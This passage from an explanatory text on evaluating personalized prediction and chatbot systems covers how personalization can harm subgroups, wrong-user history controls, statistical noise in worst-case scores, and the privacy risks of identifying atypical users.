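A low score may mean only that someone is hard to predict. Comparing the personalized system with a generic one for each group shows whether personalization helped. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) illustrates the need for this comparison with a stylized case of 101 people. The generic model predicts "no" for everyone, while the personalized model also uses each person's age group and sex.

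| Group | People | Correct answer | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 |
| All | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

Personalization cuts the total from 50 errors to 24, but every prediction for a young woman is now wrong. The personalized model adds one amount to a person's score for being young and another for being female. Each amount has to be enough for a "yes" by itself, so a young woman, who gets both, can't receive a "no". Older men gain nothing because the generic model already made no errors on them.

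Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) compared two models on census records. Adding sex, race and immigration status reduced the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%, but the error rose in six of the eight groups, by 2.8 points in the worst case. The error fell by 0.4 points in the largest group, which contained 60% of the people and so largely determined the total. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose reporting the smallest gain of any group, which here is −2.8 points.

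Suriyakumar and colleagues set two minimum conditions. Each group should do at least as well with the personalized model as with the generic one, and at least as well with its own personalized predictions as with those meant for any other group. J's chatbot would fail the second condition if J got better answers by pretending to be C.

With enough data per person, researchers can compare methods user by user. Divi and colleagues give an invented example with nine users. The method with the best average scores 79.3%, compared with 76.8% for a shared model, but it improves on the shared model for only two users. Those two gain 25 and 23 points, while the other seven lose between 1 and 8. Divi and colleagues recommend reporting the share of users who gain and the average loss among those who don't.

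Gains don't replace scores, however. If the generic and personalized models both fail J completely, J's loss from personalization is zero.

### Testing whether the system uses the right person's history

A gain over a generic model could come from information that isn't specific to the person. One check, as described earlier, is to swap users' learned preferences. Another is the wrong-user control, which replaces a person's history with someone else's and measures how far accuracy falls.

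In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found that this control can also exaggerate personalization. They trained a model to sort LaMP news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same person's record, then changed that history.

| History | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4 |
| Other people's articles, matched by category and text | 78.4 |
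| None, using a separate model trained without histories | 77.1 |
| A similar person's | 75.8 |
| None, using the model trained with histories | 74.5 |
| A random person's | 69.2 |

Using a random person's history lowered the score by 10.1 points, but using a person's own history scored only 2.3 points higher than a model trained to work without one. Much of the drop probably occurred because the random person's articles were about other topics. For people who weren't in the training data, their own history beat a similar person's by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

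On the other four LaMP tasks that Romanova and colleagues tried, replacing the user's history with a random person's made little difference. Accuracy at choosing citations was 67.1% with the right history and 67.0% with the wrong one, and the average error in predicted product ratings was 0.436 stars compared with 0.446. These gaps are about as large as those between repeated training runs. The cause could be the tasks, the scoring or how the researchers trained the models, so other systems may do better. Still, a good LaMP score is weak evidence of personalization unless it comes with a control like this.

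Benchmark makers could report the control separately for typical and atypical people. If swapping in someone else's history lowers accuracy for people with common tastes but not for people with rare ones, the system probably isn't using the histories of people with rare tastes. The replacement histories would have to be equally similar to the originals in both groups, which takes some care because few other people's histories resemble an atypical person's.

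### Separating failures from bad luck

Chance alone can make some people look badly served. In the earlier example, each user has a true accuracy of 80% and 20 test choices. Among 100 such users, the lowest observed score will typically be about 55%, and the lowest-scoring tenth will average about 63%. A low score for the worst user is therefore weak evidence that the system serves that person badly, but a score as low as J's would be stronger evidence, because there is only about a 1% chance that any of the 100 would score 40% or less.

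Noise also inflates measures of inequality. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, recommend subtracting it:

true variance ≈ observed variance of scores − average squared standard error

Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and calculated 95% intervals for the variance between groups by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data). In 1,000 repetitions, the uncorrected intervals never included the true value of zero. Subtracting the noise once didn't fix them, because resampling adds noise again. After they corrected for both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals included zero.

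The correction can change how large a difference between two methods looks. On DSP, the simulated population with five preferred styles, Zhao and colleagues report coefficients of variation of 0.27 for the standard reward model and 0.13 for PAFO, which correspond to standard deviations of about 20 and 10 points. With 20 choices per user, removing the noise lowers these to about 17 and 4 points, so PAFO reduced real inequality by more than the published figures suggest.

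The same problem affects claims about who benefits. In Romanova and colleagues' news task, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories, and the Gini index of the effects was 0.76. This doesn't show that the benefit goes to a small minority, because each person had only about five test items, and the Gini index was still 0.76 when the researchers shuffled the results among users.

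The most direct remedy is to collect more choices from each person. With 60 choices instead of 20, as in the chatbot design described earlier, the lowest score among 100 people would typically be about 67% if the predictions were equally accurate for all of them.

Pooling similar people also helps. Fifteen people with rare tastes and 20 choices each provide 300 choices, which is enough to estimate their average accuracy with a standard error of about 2 points. The slope on support rate pools information in a similar way. Researchers can also shrink each person's score toward the average, but this can hide a real J, just as shrinkage gave a poor prediction for Roberto Clemente.

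Data without recorded answers can also make estimates more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) used such data to estimate how well models predicted hospital patients' outcomes. The estimation error was 5.3 times smaller than with labeled data alone for groups defined by sex, 2.6 times smaller for race and 2.4 times smaller for age. The method infers the missing answers from the models' own scores, so it could be wrong about people like J, who usually prefers prose when a model confidently predicts "list".

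Researchers looking for the worst-served people should use half of each person's data to find them and the other half to score them. Suppose they take the 100 users for whom the system is equally accurate and pick the ten with the lowest scores on their first ten choices. These ten people would average about 56% on those choices but about 80% on their other ten, which would show that their low scores were due to chance. If the system does fail some people, the second-half average will tend to understate how badly, because the group picked will also include people who were merely unlucky.

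Li, Namkoong and Xia split the people instead of each person's choices. They use most of the people to learn which characteristics predict a high loss, measure the loss on the rest, then repeat this with a different part held out each time and average the results. This can reveal a kind of person the system fails, including people who weren't in the test. Splitting each person's choices checks how the system does for particular individuals.

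Showing that every group gains takes far more data than finding one clear failure. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula by which testing for a gain of at least 5 points in both of two equally sized groups takes at least 440 people per group. With fewer people, even the best possible test would be wrong more than 25% of the time in the worst case, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

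Each extra yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that each group should contain more people than there are groups. Nineteen characteristics create 524,288 groups, and dividing 8 billion people among them leaves about 15,000 per group, far fewer than the rule requires. They conclude that not even data on everyone alive could reliably show a gain for every group without further assumptions.

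Even an overall benefit can be hard to detect. In a dataset of joke ratings, *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) found a significant effect of personalization only in samples of 25,000 or more. Researchers whose benchmark has a few hundred users should therefore compare a few broad strata and not claim that personalization makes nobody worse off.

### How much rare users should count

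A plain average counts every user equally. If a change raises nine users' scores by 6 points each and lowers the tenth's by 50, the average rises by 0.4 points. Someone who cares only about the total benefit would accept this change. Li, Namkoong and Xia instead appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favors the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group.

They also mention the more practical concern that people may leave a service that works badly for them. The system then learns even less about others like them, so neglecting a small group now could lower the average later if that group would otherwise have grown. Even someone who cares only about averages therefore has a reason to look at rare users' scores.

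The smaller α is, the more weight the tail average gives to the worst-served people. For the list system, the tail average is 25% when α is 0.1, 50% at 0.2, 80% at 0.5 and 90% at 1, where it equals the plain average. Publishing the tail average at several values of α lets readers decide for themselves how much weight the worst-served people should get.

Equal scores are a more doubtful aim, because a developer can reach them by serving everyone worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept parity as a goal in lending and hiring but argue that it suits medicine poorly, where the principles are to help patients and not harm them. Chatbots seem closer to medicine, since better answers for J don't inherently require worse answers for A. The tail average has an advantage over the Gini index here, because lowering someone's score can never raise the tail average.

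Zhao and colleagues aim for changes that help at least one group and harm none. Applied strictly, this rule rules out making results worse for everyone, but it also rules out a change that would raise J's score from 25% to 100% if it lowered the score of A, who already does well, by one point.

Developers also can't close every gap. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested ways of helping the worst-served groups of patients, and none consistently improved on ordinary training. It also notes that the best achievable score can differ between groups, which makes the worst case hard to define. That limit also differs between individuals, so a benchmark could show people some pairs twice to measure how consistently each person answers, then report how far each person's score falls below that consistency.

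Finding atypical people also carries a privacy risk. Suriyakumar and colleagues discuss models that use characteristics such as HIV status, which can harm people if leaked. They argue that a group should get better predictions in return for providing such information. If its predictions get worse instead, its members are better off withholding the information or lying about it, and a benchmark would then miss the people who are most important to test.

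Unusual preferences can also identify a person whose name has been removed, especially in a table that lists their stratum, weight and score next to their choices. Benchmark makers can publish the scores without the conversations, merge strata that contain only a few people, and let outside researchers analyze the full records under supervision. An average over the twenty or more lowest-scoring people reveals much less about any individual than the single lowest score does.
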